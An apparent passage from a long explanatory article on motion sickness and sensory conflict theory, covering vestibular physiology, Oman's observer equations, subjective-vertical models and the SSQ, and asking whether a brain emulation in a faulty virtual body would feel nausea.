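# Nausea from mismatched senses in virtual bodies, and whether a brain emulation would suffer it

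## Nausea, the senses of motion and the simulated body

Motion sickness is nausea caused by real or apparent motion, often with pallor, sweating and drowsiness. Sailors get it from the movement of a ship, and people in virtual-reality headsets get a similar condition, cybersickness, while sitting still. The most widely accepted explanation for both is that signals from the eyes, the balance organs and the body's sense of position together form a pattern that differs from the one the brain expects. If that is right, the sickness depends on the signals rather than their source, which raises the question of whether brain emulations could have it too. These are computer models of particular nervous systems, detailed enough to behave as the originals do.

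Suppose an emulated human brain has a virtual body that walks across a virtual room. The emulation sees the walls go by, but the software that stands in for its inner ear is faulty or unfinished and keeps signaling that the head is at rest. Would the emulation feel sick? If so, would the sickness wear off in an hour, in a week, or never? Would a painkiller, or its software equivalent, relieve it?

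### What nausea is and how it arises

Hu, Loureiro and Zhang (2025), in *Sensory signals for nausea*, describe nausea as an uncomfortable feeling of distress that people associate with the digestive system. It often leads to vomiting, a coordinated reflex of the gut, the breathing muscles and the abdominal wall that an observer can count. Nausea is a sensation that can occur without vomiting and outlast it, which makes it harder to measure than vomiting, as *Postoperative nausea and vomiting* points out. The two also seem to involve different parts of the brain. The brainstem controls vomiting, while *Mechanisms of Nausea and Vomiting* places the feeling of nausea higher up, probably in the cerebral cortex, and rates current knowledge of those pathways as very basic. A virtual body with no stomach could not vomit, so the absence of vomiting would not be evidence that the emulation felt well.

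Dizziness and vertigo are also distinct from nausea. *The epidemiology and clinical presentation of acute vestibular syndromes* reproduces definitions of both from the Bárány Society, the international society of balance specialists. Dizziness is disturbed spatial orientation without a false sense of motion. Vertigo is a sense of moving when one is still, or a distorted sense of an ordinary head movement. Either can occur without nausea, and food poisoning can cause nausea without either.

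*Moving in a Moving World* (2016), a review of the motion sickness that starts in the balance organs, lists repeated yawning, headache, restlessness and apathy among its signs, as well as nausea. The Bárány Society's *Motion sickness diagnostic criteria* class motion sickness as a normal response that the right stimulus can produce in almost anyone, and as a disorder only when it is unusually severe. An accurate emulation of a healthy person would therefore be susceptible to it by default.

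*Antiemetic-associated QT prolongation*, which explains how antiemetics (drugs against nausea and vomiting) work, describes four routes by which signals that cause nausea reach the brainstem. The area postrema, a small brainstem region outside the blood-brain barrier, detects toxins and drugs in the blood. The vagus nerve carries signals from the gut, and the inner ear supplies signals of motion. Higher parts of the brain contribute fear and memory; for example, some chemotherapy patients feel sick before the infusion begins. Hu and colleagues report that cutting the branches of the vagus that serve the gut abolishes nausea from several swallowed toxins but not from motion, so the routes are separable. An emulation whose body model had no blood chemistry and no gut would still have the routes from the inner ear and the higher parts of the brain.

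### How the brain senses motion

The balance organs, or vestibular organs, lie in the inner ear. Three semicircular canals on each side sense rotation. When the head turns, the fluid inside a canal lags behind and bends an elastic flap, the cupula, which changes how the nerve fires. If the rotation continues at a steady speed, the fluid catches up, the cupula springs back and the signal dies away. *Skull vibration induced nystagmus, velocity storage and self-stability* gives the time constant of that return as about 4 seconds in humans. On a chair that turns at a steady 60 degrees per second in the dark, the canals' signal would correspond to a turn of about 22 degrees per second after 4 seconds and about 3 after 12. (Reflex eye movements last longer, with a time constant of 15 to 30 seconds, because the brainstem prolongs the signal.) When the chair stops, the fluid keeps moving and bends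 the cupula the other way, so the rider feels a turn in the opposite direction.

An artificial inner ear therefore has to reproduce the errors of a real one. During a long turn, the signal from real canals fades even though the head is still turning. If the simulated canals sent the virtual head's true speed, which is the obvious design, a brain used to fading signals would receive one that never fades.

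The otoliths, the other vestibular organs, sense tilt and linear acceleration. Laurens (2022), in *The otolith vermis*, likens them to a pendulum fixed to the head. The pendulum swings when the head tilts, and it also swings when the head accelerates in a straight line. What the otoliths register is the sum of a gravitational and an inertial acceleration,

GIA = G + A,

and no measurement of the sum alone can recover its two parts. In a car that gains speed at 2 metres per second squared, the pendulum hangs about 11.5 degrees off the vertical, exactly as it would if the passenger's head had tipped back by 11.5 degrees in a parked car.

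The brain needs the canals to tell tilt from acceleration. The canals respond to tilt, which is a rotation, but not to straight-line acceleration. In the model that Laurens defends, the brain adds up the rotation signals over time to estimate the direction of gravity, then subtracts that estimate from the otolith signal (A = GIA − G) and treats the remainder as acceleration. An older hypothesis held that the brain attributes slow changes in the otolith signal to tilt and fast ones to acceleration, without using signals from the canals. Laurens and colleagues tested this in macaques, using tilts and sideways movements matched to produce the same otolith signal. Of 229 cells recorded in the nodulus and uvula, two lobules of the cerebellum, 71 responded mainly to tilt and 81 mainly to the sideways movement. Cells that received only the otolith signal could not have told the movements apart.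 The older hypothesis is still partly right, because errors build up as the brain adds up the rotation signals, so it still mistakes slow, sustained acceleration for tilt.

If the model is right, a fault in one simulated organ would make the brain misread the signals from another. If the otoliths worked but the canals were frozen, every quick nod of the virtual head would change the otolith signal without a matching rotation signal from the canals, as a lurch forward or back does.

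When a train moves across an observer's view, the image looks much the same whether the train or the observer is moving, and a large moving scene can produce vection, the illusion of moving oneself. Proprioception, the sense of where the limbs and trunk are and how they move, comes from receptors in muscles, tendons and joints. *Nutritional and Behavioral Countermeasures as Medication Approaches to Relieve Motion Sickness* describes how the picture in virtual reality creates an illusion of movement while the inner ear, muscles and joints register no corresponding change. But the emulation in the virtual room is walking on virtual legs, so its proprioception may well agree with its eyes, leaving only the inner ear in conflict. Because the inner ear senses acceleration, it would have nothing to register from constant speed in a straight line. The missing signals are those of starting, stopping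 and turning, and of the bob of the head at each step.

The brain also gets information about movement from its own commands to the muscles. It keeps a copy of each command and uses it to predict the signals the senses should send. *Vestibular and Multi-Sensory Influences Upon Self-Motion Perception* explains that subtracting this prediction from the actual signal leaves, in theory, only the motion imposed by the outside world. The nerve from the inner ear fires in the same way whether a monkey turns its own head or an experimenter turns it. At the next stage, in the brainstem, many neurons respond about 70 per cent less when the monkey makes the movement itself.

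Zobeiri and Cullen (2024), in *Cerebellar Purkinje cells combine sensory and motor information*, looked for the source of that cancellation. They recorded 63 Purkinje cells, the output neurons of the cerebellar cortex, in two rhesus monkeys. Taken together, the cells responded over 80 per cent less to head turns that the monkeys made themselves than to matching turns that the apparatus imposed. When a monkey turned its head while a turntable rotated its whole body, the cells still responded to the turntable's motion, so the suppression was specific to the motion the monkey made itself. On some trials the researchers unexpectedly held the head still just as the monkey tried to turn it. The neck muscles pulled but the head did not move, and 80 per cent of the cells still changed their firing. A model that pooled about 40 such cells reproduced the cancellation in the brainstem.

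A head held still while the brain commands it to move is the closest natural counterpart to the emulation's situation. The brain predicts motion, but the inner ear stays at rest. Zobeiri and Cullen were not studying sickness, and a fraction of a second of restraint is very different from an hour's walk in a virtual body. But their result locates the prediction inside the brain, so a faithful brain model would generate it even if the designers of the virtual body had never considered it.

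The vestibulo-ocular reflex (VOR) can be used to test whether motion signals are correct. When the head turns, this reflex turns the eyes the other way to keep the image steady. VOR gain is eye speed divided by head speed. If the head turns right at 200 degrees per second and the eyes turn left at 190, the gain is 0.95 and the image barely slips. If the eyes turn at only 120, the gain is 0.6 and the image slides across the retina at 80 degrees per second. *Factors affecting variability in vestibulo-ocular reflex gain* gives a normal adult range of roughly 0.80 to 1.20 and notes that clinicians usually treat anything below 0.8 as abnormal. In an emulation with an accurate brainstem, simulated canals that sent 60 per cent of the proper signal should produce a gain near 0.6, at least until the reflex adapted. An engineer could detect this fault from the eye movements without asking the emulation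 how it felt.

### Nociception, pain and analgesia

Nociception is the detection and signalling of actual or threatened tissue damage. It can raise blood pressure or pull a hand off a stove, but UCSF's *Nociception versus Pain* stresses that none of this implies a sensation. The International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) defines pain as an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience of the kind that goes with actual or potential tissue damage. Each can occur without the other. *Pain Perception and Modulation* gives the examples of posture adjustments that people make without noticing and of phantom limb pain, where the limb that hurts no longer exists. IASP (2012) uses "nociception" for animals and for people who cannot say what they feel, to leave open whether they feel pain, and the same caution suits an emulated mouse.

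Analgesia is the reduction or removal of pain, by a drug or by a change to the nervous system or its model. In an emulation, the body software can stop activating the simulated pain receptors, which removes nociception from the body altogether. Alternatively, a change to the brain model can dull the pain while the receptors keep firing.

Nausea is unpleasant, as pain is, but motion sickness involves no tissue damage and gives pain receptors nothing to detect, so analgesia seemingly should not relieve it. However, nausea and pain signals pass through some of the same brainstem relays, and painkilling drugs have other effects. Opioids often cause nausea, and *Opioid-Induced Nausea Involves a Vestibular Problem Preventable by Head-Rest*, an experiment on 36 healthy men, traces at least part of that nausea to a disturbed sense of head motion. A faithful simulation of an opioid might therefore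 worsen nausea during the walk across the virtual room.

### Brain emulation and the body it needs

A brain emulation is more than a program that produces the right behaviour. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, give a formal version of the difference. Let x(t) be the state of a system at time t, I its inputs and O(t) its outputs, with

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t)).

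A second system simulates the first if, from nearly the same starting state, the same inputs yield the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first if its internal rule of change is also f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of states. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary, which can imitate the diarist's style without any of the causal structure of the diarist's brain. The model could write a convincing complaint of seasickness, but this would be evidence of what the diary contained. An emulation's complaint would come from activity in a copy of the circuits that make the original person sick.

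Physiology can address whether the circuits would be active and what behaviour would follow, but it cannot by itself show that anyone would feel that activity or suffer from it. Sandberg and Bostrom use a separate term, mind emulation, for a brain emulation good enough to produce the experiences of a mind. Zanichelli and colleagues leave consciousness out of their scope.

Virtual embodiment means connecting a brain or its emulation to a simulated or remote body that supplies its senses and carries out its movements. In Sandberg and Bostrom's design, a body simulator turns the emulation's motor signals into movement and sends sensory signals back, while an environment simulator keeps track of the surroundings. A robot body can replace the virtual one, with software to translate between nerve signals and hardware. The streams that matter for nausea and pain are these:

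| Stream | What the software has to compute | A fault that could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | The image at each retina as eyes, head and body move | A picture that lags behind the head |
| Semicircular canals | Fluid movement in each canal, including its fading | A constant resting signal, or one that never fades |
| Otoliths | The sum of gravity and inertial acceleration | Gravity present, acceleration missing |
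| Proprioception | Stretch and tension in muscles and tendons | Seated legs while the picture walks |
| Nociception | Receptor activity under excessive force or heat | Damage signals from an unharmed body |

The copy of the motor command is absent from the table because the brain model produces it internally.

None of the motion streams seems to need much computing power. Sandberg and Bostrom call the computing needs of the balance signals minuscule next to those of the other senses, so a faulty inner ear would more likely come from neglect than from a lack of computing power. Neglect is plausible because they think existing game engines might be an adequate environment for testing and development, though they grant that these engines cover only sight and sound. If developers added a walking body to such an environment and left the inner ear for later, the result would be the case of the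 virtual room.

"Leaving it for later" can mean two physiologically different things. A healthy vestibular nerve fires steadily when the head is still. Software that sends this resting activity during a walk signals that the head is still, which contradicts the eyes. Software that sends nothing is closer to the case of a patient who has lost both balance organs, and *Moving in a Moving World* reports that such people do not become motion sick.

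For mammals, all this is still in the future. Zanichelli and colleagues found meaningful progress only in small organisms such as worms, flies and larval fish, and even there researchers did not yet routinely connect brain models to interactive bodies.

### Occurrence, persistence and response to analgesia

The case of the virtual room raises three questions, each with different evidence. The first is whether nausea would occur at all, which depends on whether mismatched signals are enough to cause it when no real body is moving. Relevant evidence comes from experiments in which the eyes and inner ear receive conflicting signals, studies of patients without balance organs, and studies of animals in which researchers switch the relevant neurons on and off directly.

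How long an emulation's nausea would last depends on whether it could learn to adjust to the mismatch. Seasick passengers often recover while the ship is still rolling, so a mismatch that makes someone ill on the first day may not do so on the fifth. An emulation could adapt only if its model included the synaptic changes that let brains learn, and presumably only if the mismatch were regular enough to learn. Records of long exposure at sea and in headsets are the obvious evidence on how long adaptation takes.

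Sandberg has proposed virtual painkillers for emulated animals, so it matters in practice how far nausea depends on the mechanisms of pain. People born unable to feel pain can show whether nausea needs those mechanisms, and drug trials can show how painkillers affect people in motion. The two answers may differ. An emulation might be sick for an hour and then adapt, with painkillers making no difference, or it might stay sick for as long as the fault lasted and get relief from a drug that acted on the balance system as well as on pain.

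## The theory of sensory conflict and its equations

Whether the emulation in the virtual room would feel sick depends on which kind of mismatch causes sickness. Researchers have changed their minds about which kind it is more than once since 1931.

### From disagreeing senses to wrong expectations

*Brainstem processing of vestibular sensory exafference* (Oman and Cullen, 2014) lists several facts about seasickness and similar illnesses that overstimulation of the balance organs does not explain. Jumping stimulates these organs strongly but does not make people sick. Some people feel sick in a wide-screen cinema, even though their heads are still. Sailors who have got used to a ship can feel ill again when they come ashore, and drivers suffer less than their passengers, even though the car moves them all in the same way.

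Claremont's alternative, in a 1931 article on the psychology of seasickness, was an "unaccustomed conflict" between sensations that normally go together in other ways. Others had noticed before then that the eyes and the inner ear disagree at sea. According to Oman (1982), in *A Heuristic Mathematical Model for the Dynamics of Sensory Conflict*, Claremont was the first to suggest that such conflict lay behind motion sickness of every kind. In 1975 Reason and Brand sorted the known causes by which signals disagreed and how:

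| | Eyes against balance organs | Canals against otoliths |
|---|---|---|
| Both signal motion, and the signals contradict each other | Watching waves from a ship | Tilting the head while the body spins |
| Only the eyes, or only the canals, signal as they should | A driving simulator with a wide screen and no moving platform | Weightlessness |
| Only the balance organs, or only the otoliths, signal as they should | Reading in a car | Long rotation about a horizontal axis, as on a barbecue spit |

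An emulation that sees the walls go by while its inner ear signals rest belongs with the motionless simulator.

Three years later Reason gave up the definition behind this table. The sense organs work at different speeds and in different codes, so the brain cannot compare their signals directly, and which combinations are normal depends on what a person is used to. Adaptation was the strongest evidence against the old definition. A passenger's symptoms fade during a long voyage even though the signals from the eyes and the inner ear conflict as much as ever, so that conflict alone cannot cause them. Reason concluded that the relevant conflict is between incoming signals and those the brain has learned to expect from experience.

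Bos (2007), in *Why cybersickness*, gives an example that fits Reason's version better than Claremont's. When someone turns at a steady speed in an upright chair with the lights on, the canals' signal fades within seconds while the eyes keep registering the turn. The two senses conflict, but generally nobody gets sick, presumably because the canals have always behaved this way and the brain expects it.

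Reason's model has two parts, a "neural store" and a comparator. The store holds pairs of motor commands and the sensory signals that have usually followed them. When a person moves, the brain looks up the command in the store, and the comparator subtracts the stored signals from the incoming ones to get the mismatch. The sickness grows with the size of the mismatch and the number of senses involved. As the person gains practice with a new combination of commands and signals, the store adds the new pairs and the sickness eases, until the lookup returns the right signals and the mismatch disappears. The old pairs stay in the store, which is why people readjust to land faster than they adjusted to the sea.

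Whether an emulation gets sick should therefore depend on its history. A model built from an adult's brain would keep the sensory expectations stored over decades in a biological body, and an inner ear that sent no signals would contradict them from the first step. An emulation that had somehow grown up without those signals would not expect them. The same software fault should sicken only the first emulation, even though the eyes and inner ear disagree equally in both.

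### Oman's observer model

Reason's store works like a dictionary, which Oman found hard to put into mathematics because, for instance, it was unclear where one entry should end and the next begin. Oman replaced it with a running calculation that control engineers call an observer. An aircraft's control system often cannot measure everything it needs, so it simulates the aircraft, predicts the instrument readings, and uses the prediction errors to correct the simulation. The brain has a similar problem, since the signals from the canals fade and the otoliths cannot distinguish gravity from acceleration.

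The model starts with the real body. Let x be a list of numbers that describe its state, such as the angles of the joints and the deflection of the cupula in each canal. Then

dx/dt = Ax + B(m + n) and a = Sx + noise.

Here m stands for the brain's commands to the muscles and n for outside forces, such as those from a lurching deck. The matrix A describes how the body and sense organs behave when left alone, and B describes how forces change that behaviour. The symbol a stands for the signals that reach the brain, and S describes how the sense organs produce them from the state of the body.

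The brain has no direct access to x. It keeps an estimate, x̂, along with its own versions of the three matrices, Â, B̂ and Ŝ, which together are its internal model of the body. From these it calculates the signals it ought to be receiving:

â = Ŝx̂.

The sensory conflict is the difference between the received and the expected signals:

c = a − â.

The brain then uses the conflict to correct its estimate:

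dx̂/dt = Âx̂ + B̂m + Kc.

The first two terms on the right predict how the body will move, given the commands just sent. The last term moves the estimate towards the sensory signals, and K sets how much weight each sense gets, with noisier senses getting less. The brain then issues new commands in proportion to the difference between the desired state and the estimated state.

Suppose the emulation turns its virtual head at 100 degrees per second. If we ignore the fading of canal signals, the internal model predicts a canal signal of 100. The unfinished software sends 0, so the conflict in that channel is −100. Signals from vision and the neck muscles match the model's predictions, so they add no conflict. The correction term pulls the estimate towards "not turning", even though the eyes and neck signal a turn. The same thing happens at the next head turn.

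In Oman's notation, the fault is that S has changed and Ŝ has not. Lasting conflict develops whenever one of the brain's three matrices stops matching the real one, and Oman offers this as a mathematical definition of "sensory rearrangement", a term from experiments with vision-distorting glasses. Conflict can also arise while all three matrices are correct. A passenger in turbulence has a correct internal model but cannot predict n, the outside force. A driver can predict the car's movements because they follow from the driver's own commands, and the term B̂m accounts for them. An emulation walking under its own control could predict its movements in the same way, but this would not protect it from conflict, because the sensory signal it predicts would never arrive.

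The model also suggests how a picture alone can cause nausea. A convincing moving scene shifts the estimate x̂ towards "I am moving", which changes the signal the brain expects from the inner ear. If the viewer is sitting still, the inner ear doesn't send that signal. On this reading, cinema and simulator sickness still come from a conflict between the expected and actual signals from the balance organs, even though the picture triggers it.

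An engineer could object that the calculation doesn't need c as a separate quantity. The equation for the estimate can be rearranged so that the sensory signals enter directly and a single feedback loop, with the matrix Â − KŜ, computes the same estimate without a conflict signal anywhere in the system. Oman accepts the mathematics but replies that such a system could not detect that its model of the body had gone out of date, whereas people do adapt, and that motion sickness is itself the best evidence that the brain calculates the conflict explicitly. This last argument is nearly circular, since the conflict was supposed to explain the sickness. A program that only had to balance and walk like a person could use the rearranged version and have nothing in it to cause nausea, but a brain emulation would copy whichever arrangement the brain uses.

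### From conflict to discomfort

Conflict is never quite zero, according to Oman, because nerves are noisy and people get jostled. The model therefore needs a further stage to explain why most people feel well most of the time. It begins by boiling the conflict down to one number,

h = cᵀTc,

where the matrix T holds a person's sensitivity to each kind of conflict. With a single channel this is just a constant times c². Squaring removes the sign, which fits the observation that spinning to the left is as nauseating as spinning to the right. It also plays down small conflicts, since half the conflict counts for a quarter as much.

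The timing comes from an experiment by Bock and Oman. Volunteers wore glasses that swapped left and right, and turned their heads about twice a second to look at targets, for several minutes at a time. Between bouts they rested with their eyes closed. Each volunteer picked a moderate level of discomfort, called it 10, and rated other levels against it. In the first bout, discomfort took a long time to appear. In later bouts it came on quickly, rose at a growing rate, and in many volunteers kept rising for a few moments after the head stopped. It then fell only partly, and the level it fell to gradually rose from bout to bout. Most volunteers needed several hours to recover completely.

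Oman reproduced this with two parallel averaging processes. The fast process averages the conflict over one or two minutes, while the slow one averages it over 30 to 60 minutes and eventually contributes much more. The person feels nothing until the sum of the two crosses a threshold, above which discomfort grows faster than the sum. Someone can therefore build up to sickness for a quarter of an hour without noticing, and afterwards feel better within minutes but remain close to the threshold for an hour or more.

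Oman revised this part of the model in a later review, *Motion sickness* (1990). In the newer version, according to *Amplitude and Temporal Dynamics of Motion Sickness*, the slow path also controls the gain of the fast one, so a person who has recently been sick reacts more strongly to the same motion. *Objective and subjective responses to motion sickness* found this hypersensitivity during tests in a moving car, and notes that models that only add up conflict over time cannot account for it. If the model is right, a short break from a faulty virtual body would give an emulation quick relief, but the emulation would get sick sooner in the next session than in the first.

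### One conflict instead of many

Oman's conflict is a list of numbers, one for each sensory channel, and the theory does not specify which of them matter. In 1998 Bles, Bos and colleagues proposed that people get sick from only one conflict, the difference between the sensed direction of gravity and the direction the brain expects. Bos and Bles (1998), in *Modelling motion sickness and subjective vertical mismatch detailed for vertical motions*, combined this "subjective vertical" idea with an internal model like Oman's and fitted the result to seasickness data.

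To find the vertical, the brain has to extract gravity from the otoliths' mixed signal. Bos describes the estimate g̃ by

dg̃/dt = (f − g̃)/τ − ω × g̃,

where f is the mixed signal, ω is the head's rotation as reported by the canals and the eyes, and τ is somewhere between 1 and 5 seconds. The term (f − g̃)/τ drags the estimate slowly towards whatever the otoliths register, which is how sustained acceleration comes to feel like tilt. The term ω × g̃ turns it at once when the head turns.

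The internal model runs a copy of the same filter, and the conflict is the gap between its vertical and the sensed one. For motion in a straight line, Irmak, Pool and colleagues (2023), in *Validating models of sensory conflict and perception for motion sickness prediction*, derive the ratio of conflict to acceleration as

c/f = s / (τs² + (1 + Kₐτ)s + K_g),

in which s is the Laplace variable, which stands for rate of change, and Kₐ and K_g are the strengths of two corrections inside the model. This ratio is small for very slow motion, because the internal model has time to keep up, and small for very fast motion, because the filter smooths it away. It peaks in between, at a frequency of √(K_g/τ)/2π. Kotian, Irmak and colleagues (2024), in *The role of vision in sensory integration models*, list values of τ = 5 seconds, K_g = 5 and Kₐ = 1 for one version of the model. These put the peak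 at 0.16 cycles per second, where the conflict is a sixth of the acceleration. At one cycle per second it is only about a thirtieth. People on ships and in moving cabins do get sickest at around 0.2 cycles per second, and the model's account of this peak is its main success.

The equation does less well at predicting how sickness differs between directions of motion. Irmak and colleagues point out that up-and-down motion is most sickening in a narrow band around 0.2 cycles per second, while sideways motion is about equally sickening anywhere from 0.03 to 0.3. The equation is the same for both directions, so it gives different answers only if each direction has its own constants.

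The two theories differ on which software faults would matter. With frozen canals, Oman's model produces a conflict each time the emulation turns its head left or right. The subjective-vertical model produces almost none, because a turn about the vertical axis doesn't change the direction of gravity relative to the head (ω × g̃ is zero when the two point along the same line). Nodding does produce a conflict in this model, because the direction changes and the internal model predicts the change, but without the canals the sensed vertical arrives seconds late. If Bles and Bos are right, an engineer short of time should get head tilts right first and could leave turns for later.

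Sight can also shift the perceived vertical. Bos mentions that tilted rooms and scenes that roll about a horizontal axis make a seated viewer feel tilted by a fixed angle. In this model, a steady illusion is harmless because the internal estimate soon adjusts to it. Only a vertical that keeps changing unexpectedly makes people sick. Bles and Wertheim (2000) therefore applied the model to virtual environments, using the vertical in place of Oman's conflict vector.

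### A worked example

Turning a conflict into a prediction takes two more steps, which Wada and Bos (2025), in *Theoretical considerations on models of vestibular self-motion perception*, explain. Small conflicts do not make people sick however long they last, and very large ones cannot make more than everybody sick, so the model passes the conflict d through an S-shaped curve called a Hill function:

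h = d²/(b² + d²).

The constant b is the conflict at which h reaches one half. Since sickness builds up over tens of minutes, the model then applies a delay with a time constant μ. For a conflict that starts at time zero and stays the same, the predicted percentage of people who vomit is

P · h · [1 − (1 + t/μ)e^(−t/μ)],

where P is the highest percentage possible.

Take as illustrative values b = 0.5 metres per second squared, P = 85 per cent and μ = 12 minutes, and let the conflict be 0.5 as well. Then h = 0.25/(0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5, and the prediction can never rise above 85 × 0.5 = 42.5 per cent. After 12 minutes the bracket equals 1 − 2e⁻¹, or 0.264, which gives 11 per cent. After 36 minutes it equals 1 − 4e⁻³, or 0.801, which gives 34 per cent. Half and double the conflict work out as follows:

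| Conflict (m/s²) | 12 minutes | 36 minutes | 60 minutes | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4% | 14% | 16% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 34% | 41% | 42.5% |
| 1.0 | 18% | 54% | 65% | 68% |

The percentages describe the share of a varied population that would vomit. For one emulation, 34 per cent can only express uncertainty about how susceptible that brain is. A thousand identical copies in identical rooms would not split into 340 that vomited and 660 that did not. The figure also does not measure how bad anyone feels short of vomiting, which is of more interest for a virtual body without a stomach. Wada and Bos report that newer versions predict a graded symptom score instead.

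### What happens if the conflict goes on

The numbers in the table rise and then level off. The formula has no term for adaptation, so for a constant conflict it predicts that 42.5 per cent of people are sick after two hours, two weeks or two years. It would also predict that nausea in a permanently faulty virtual body never ends, but only because it leaves out adaptation.

Reason's model gives the opposite result for the same case because the brain revises its expectations, so the fault stays but the conflict shrinks. If learning halved the conflict every day (an invented rate), starting from 0.5, the limit in the worked example would fall from 42.5 per cent on the first day to 17 on the second, 5 on the third and about 1 on the fourth. The sickness falls faster than the conflict because of the squares in the Hill function.

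Bos also assumes that a lasting conflict triggers an update of the internal model, but the equations for sickness do not include the update. Oman acknowledged the same gap in the observer model, which can describe a person before and after adaptation but cannot predict how long adaptation will take. Control theory had no general rule for the best way to learn a changed body, and the physiology was not understood well enough to derive one.

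Oman distinguishes several ways in which a person could stop being sick, and they would leave an emulation in different conditions. The brain could correct its internal model so that it expected no signals from an inner ear that sent none, which would remove the conflict. It could learn to ignore the inner ear by reducing that sense's weight in K. This would be reasonable if the organ had stopped working, but it would waste good information if the organ's signals had only changed. Or the brain could become less sensitive to the conflict without reducing it, through a smaller T or a higher threshold. Most of the research Oman reviewed found that adaptation was specific to the motion that had produced it, as correction of the internal model would imply, but some also found weaker protection that carried over to other motions.

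The brain can correct its internal model only if the mismatch is regular. A new Ŝ can account for canals that always send a resting signal, or a picture that always lags by the same tenth of a second. A fault that came and went at random would act like turbulence on a passenger, and the brain could at best learn how large the jolts tend to be. Oman also notes that, unless outside forces are predictable, the brain can learn how its body has changed only by moving. An emulation that kept still to avoid feeling sick would therefore delay its recovery.

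### How well the models predict

If motion sickness comes from errors in the brain's estimate of motion, one model with one set of constants should predict both what people feel their bodies doing and how sick they get. Irmak and colleagues tested three models of different design against published experiments in the dark. All three matched the illusions of movement well, but none could then reproduce the full range of sickness data, and the best constants for perception differed from the best ones for sickness. Kotian and colleagues added vision and got a similar result. A version of the subjective-vertical model predicted sickness well but got several illusions of tilt wrong. A model from research on pilots' disorientation predicted the illusions correctly but not the sickness.

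Some versions of the subjective-vertical model can predict a feeling of tilt that lasts indefinitely after the motion stops. Wada and Bos worked out where each version settles and showed that only one always returns to a plausible estimate of upright, whatever motion came before. That version also reproduced two well-known illusions, the feeling of tilt during sustained acceleration and the feeling of moving in a circle while staying upright, as on a Ferris wheel. It is the best candidate so far for a single model of both perception and sickness, although reproducing two illusions is a modest test.

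Engineers already apply the theory, although it is not settled. *Reducing Discomfort in Driving Simulators* (2025) describes a controller that predicts, a short time ahead, the gap between the sensed and the expected vertical for possible movements of the simulator's platform, and tries to keep that gap small. A book from Delft University of Technology, *Motion Perception and Sickness Modelling and Prediction for Automated Driving and Simulators*, reports that such an algorithm cut sickness by more than half without making the simulator less realistic. *Personalizing motion sickness models* (2025) combines the subjective-vertical conflict with a second stage that accumulates the conflict over time and is fitted to each individual. The fitting matters because vulnerability varies widely. Lackner (2014), in *Motion sickness*, puts its range in the normal population at about 10,000 to 1.

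These results show that the calculated conflict tracks something that matters for sickness. They are weaker evidence that the brain calculates this conflict, because a formula fitted to sickness data can be useful without describing the mechanism. The same kind of controller could still help designers of an imperfect virtual body choose the least sickening way to run it.

### Neurons that respond to unexpected motion

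When Oman wrote the 1990 review, nobody had identified a neuron that carried a conflict signal, and critics suspected that there were none. By 2014 there were candidates, the brainstem neurons that respond much less when a monkey turns its own head. Oman and Cullen place them in the vestibular nuclei, where the nerve from the inner ear ends, and report a similar reduction, of 61 per cent, for movements in a straight line. Some cells in the fastigial nucleus, one of the cerebellum's output nuclei, behave the same way. These cells signal very nearly the quantity c in Oman's equations, and they normally steady the head and body after an unexpected push.

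The brain cancels the inner ear's signal only if proprioceptive signals from the neck muscles and joints match the movement that the command should have produced. A virtual body with perfect canals and otoliths could therefore still produce a conflict signal if its neck were simulated incorrectly. The cells would fire as though an outside force had pushed the head.

It is much less certain whether such cells cause sickness. Oman and Cullen speculate that they would be very active in weightlessness, during long passive motion and after the loss of the balance organs. The last case is a problem for the theory, because people without working balance organs do not get motion sick. Oman and Cullen also report a negative result relevant to virtual reality. Moving stripes, which give people a strong illusion of turning, did not activate these cells in monkeys that were sitting still. The conflict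 in purely visual sickness may arise elsewhere in the brain, or stripes may be too poor a stimulus for a monkey. The emulation in the virtual room differs from those monkeys because it commands its own movements and its brain predicts their effects.

In 2014 it was also unknown whether these cells connect to the parts of the brain that produce nausea. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Neural Mechanism of Motion Sickness Alleviation by Anticipatory Sound*, have since found cells in the vestibular nuclei of mice that drive sickness-like behaviour. The cells they found connect to, among other places, the nucleus of the solitary tract, the brainstem relay for signals from the internal organs. Somebody would still have to show that the cells that cancel self-made motion also cause sickness, or that they drive the cells that do.

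### Why nausea, and how to measure conflict

The equations do not explain why a wrong prediction about movement should cause nausea rather than a headache or mere surprise. Claremont thought, and Treisman argued again in 1977, that the brain mistakes the conflict for a sign of poisoning. Oman considered the possibility that conflict signals spill over into nearby vomiting circuits when they last too long. Animals rarely travelled passively before there were boats and carts, so there was little selection against this flaw. An emulation would inherit the connection between conflict and nausea under either explanation.

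*The gut feeling in motion sickness*, a review of the connections between brain and body, argues that the classical model also lacks a path by which the body's reaction feeds back into the brain. If that path contributes much to the misery, an emulation with no simulated gut might suffer less than the equations predict.

More fundamentally, nobody has measured conflict in a person independently of the sickness it is meant to explain. *Amplitude and Temporal Dynamics of Motion Sickness* assumes that conflict is proportional to the seat's acceleration, while *Objective and subjective responses to motion sickness* uses the car's sideways acceleration. Kotian and colleagues use constants that earlier researchers had chosen to fit sickness data. The theory can therefore accommodate most results by attributing sickness to conflict and a lack of sickness to adaptation. Lackner concluded in 2014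 that no fully adequate theory of motion sickness existed. *How Early Can You Tell?* (2026) includes unstable posture and strained eye movements among the rival explanations of cybersickness.

The constants that Irmak and colleagues fitted to perception come closest to an independent measure, but they only partly predicted sickness. Recordings from the brainstem cells would be better, but no one can make them in a seasick passenger. In an emulation, an experimenter could in principle read the activity of every cell at once and compare it with the emulation's own reports of how it felt. This would test the theory directly, but only if someone had first identified which cells carry the expectation.

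## Laboratory experiments on people, and the rival explanations

No one can yet measure sensory conflict in a living person, but experimenters can change it. If people go through the same motion twice and only the conflict differs, a difference in sickness is evidence for the theory. The strength of that evidence depends partly on what the experimenters count as sickness.

### How researchers score sickness

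Researchers usually measure the sickness with the Simulator Sickness Questionnaire (SSQ), which Kennedy and colleagues published in 1993 after work on Navy flight simulators. It lists 16 symptoms, and the person rates each from 0 (none) to 3 (severe). Seven symptoms count towards each of three scores, for nausea, eye trouble and disorientation, and some symptoms count towards two of them. The scorer multiplies the nausea sum by 9.54, the eye-trouble sum by 7.58 and the disorientation sum by 13.92. The total score is the three sums before multiplication, added together and multiplied by 3.74.

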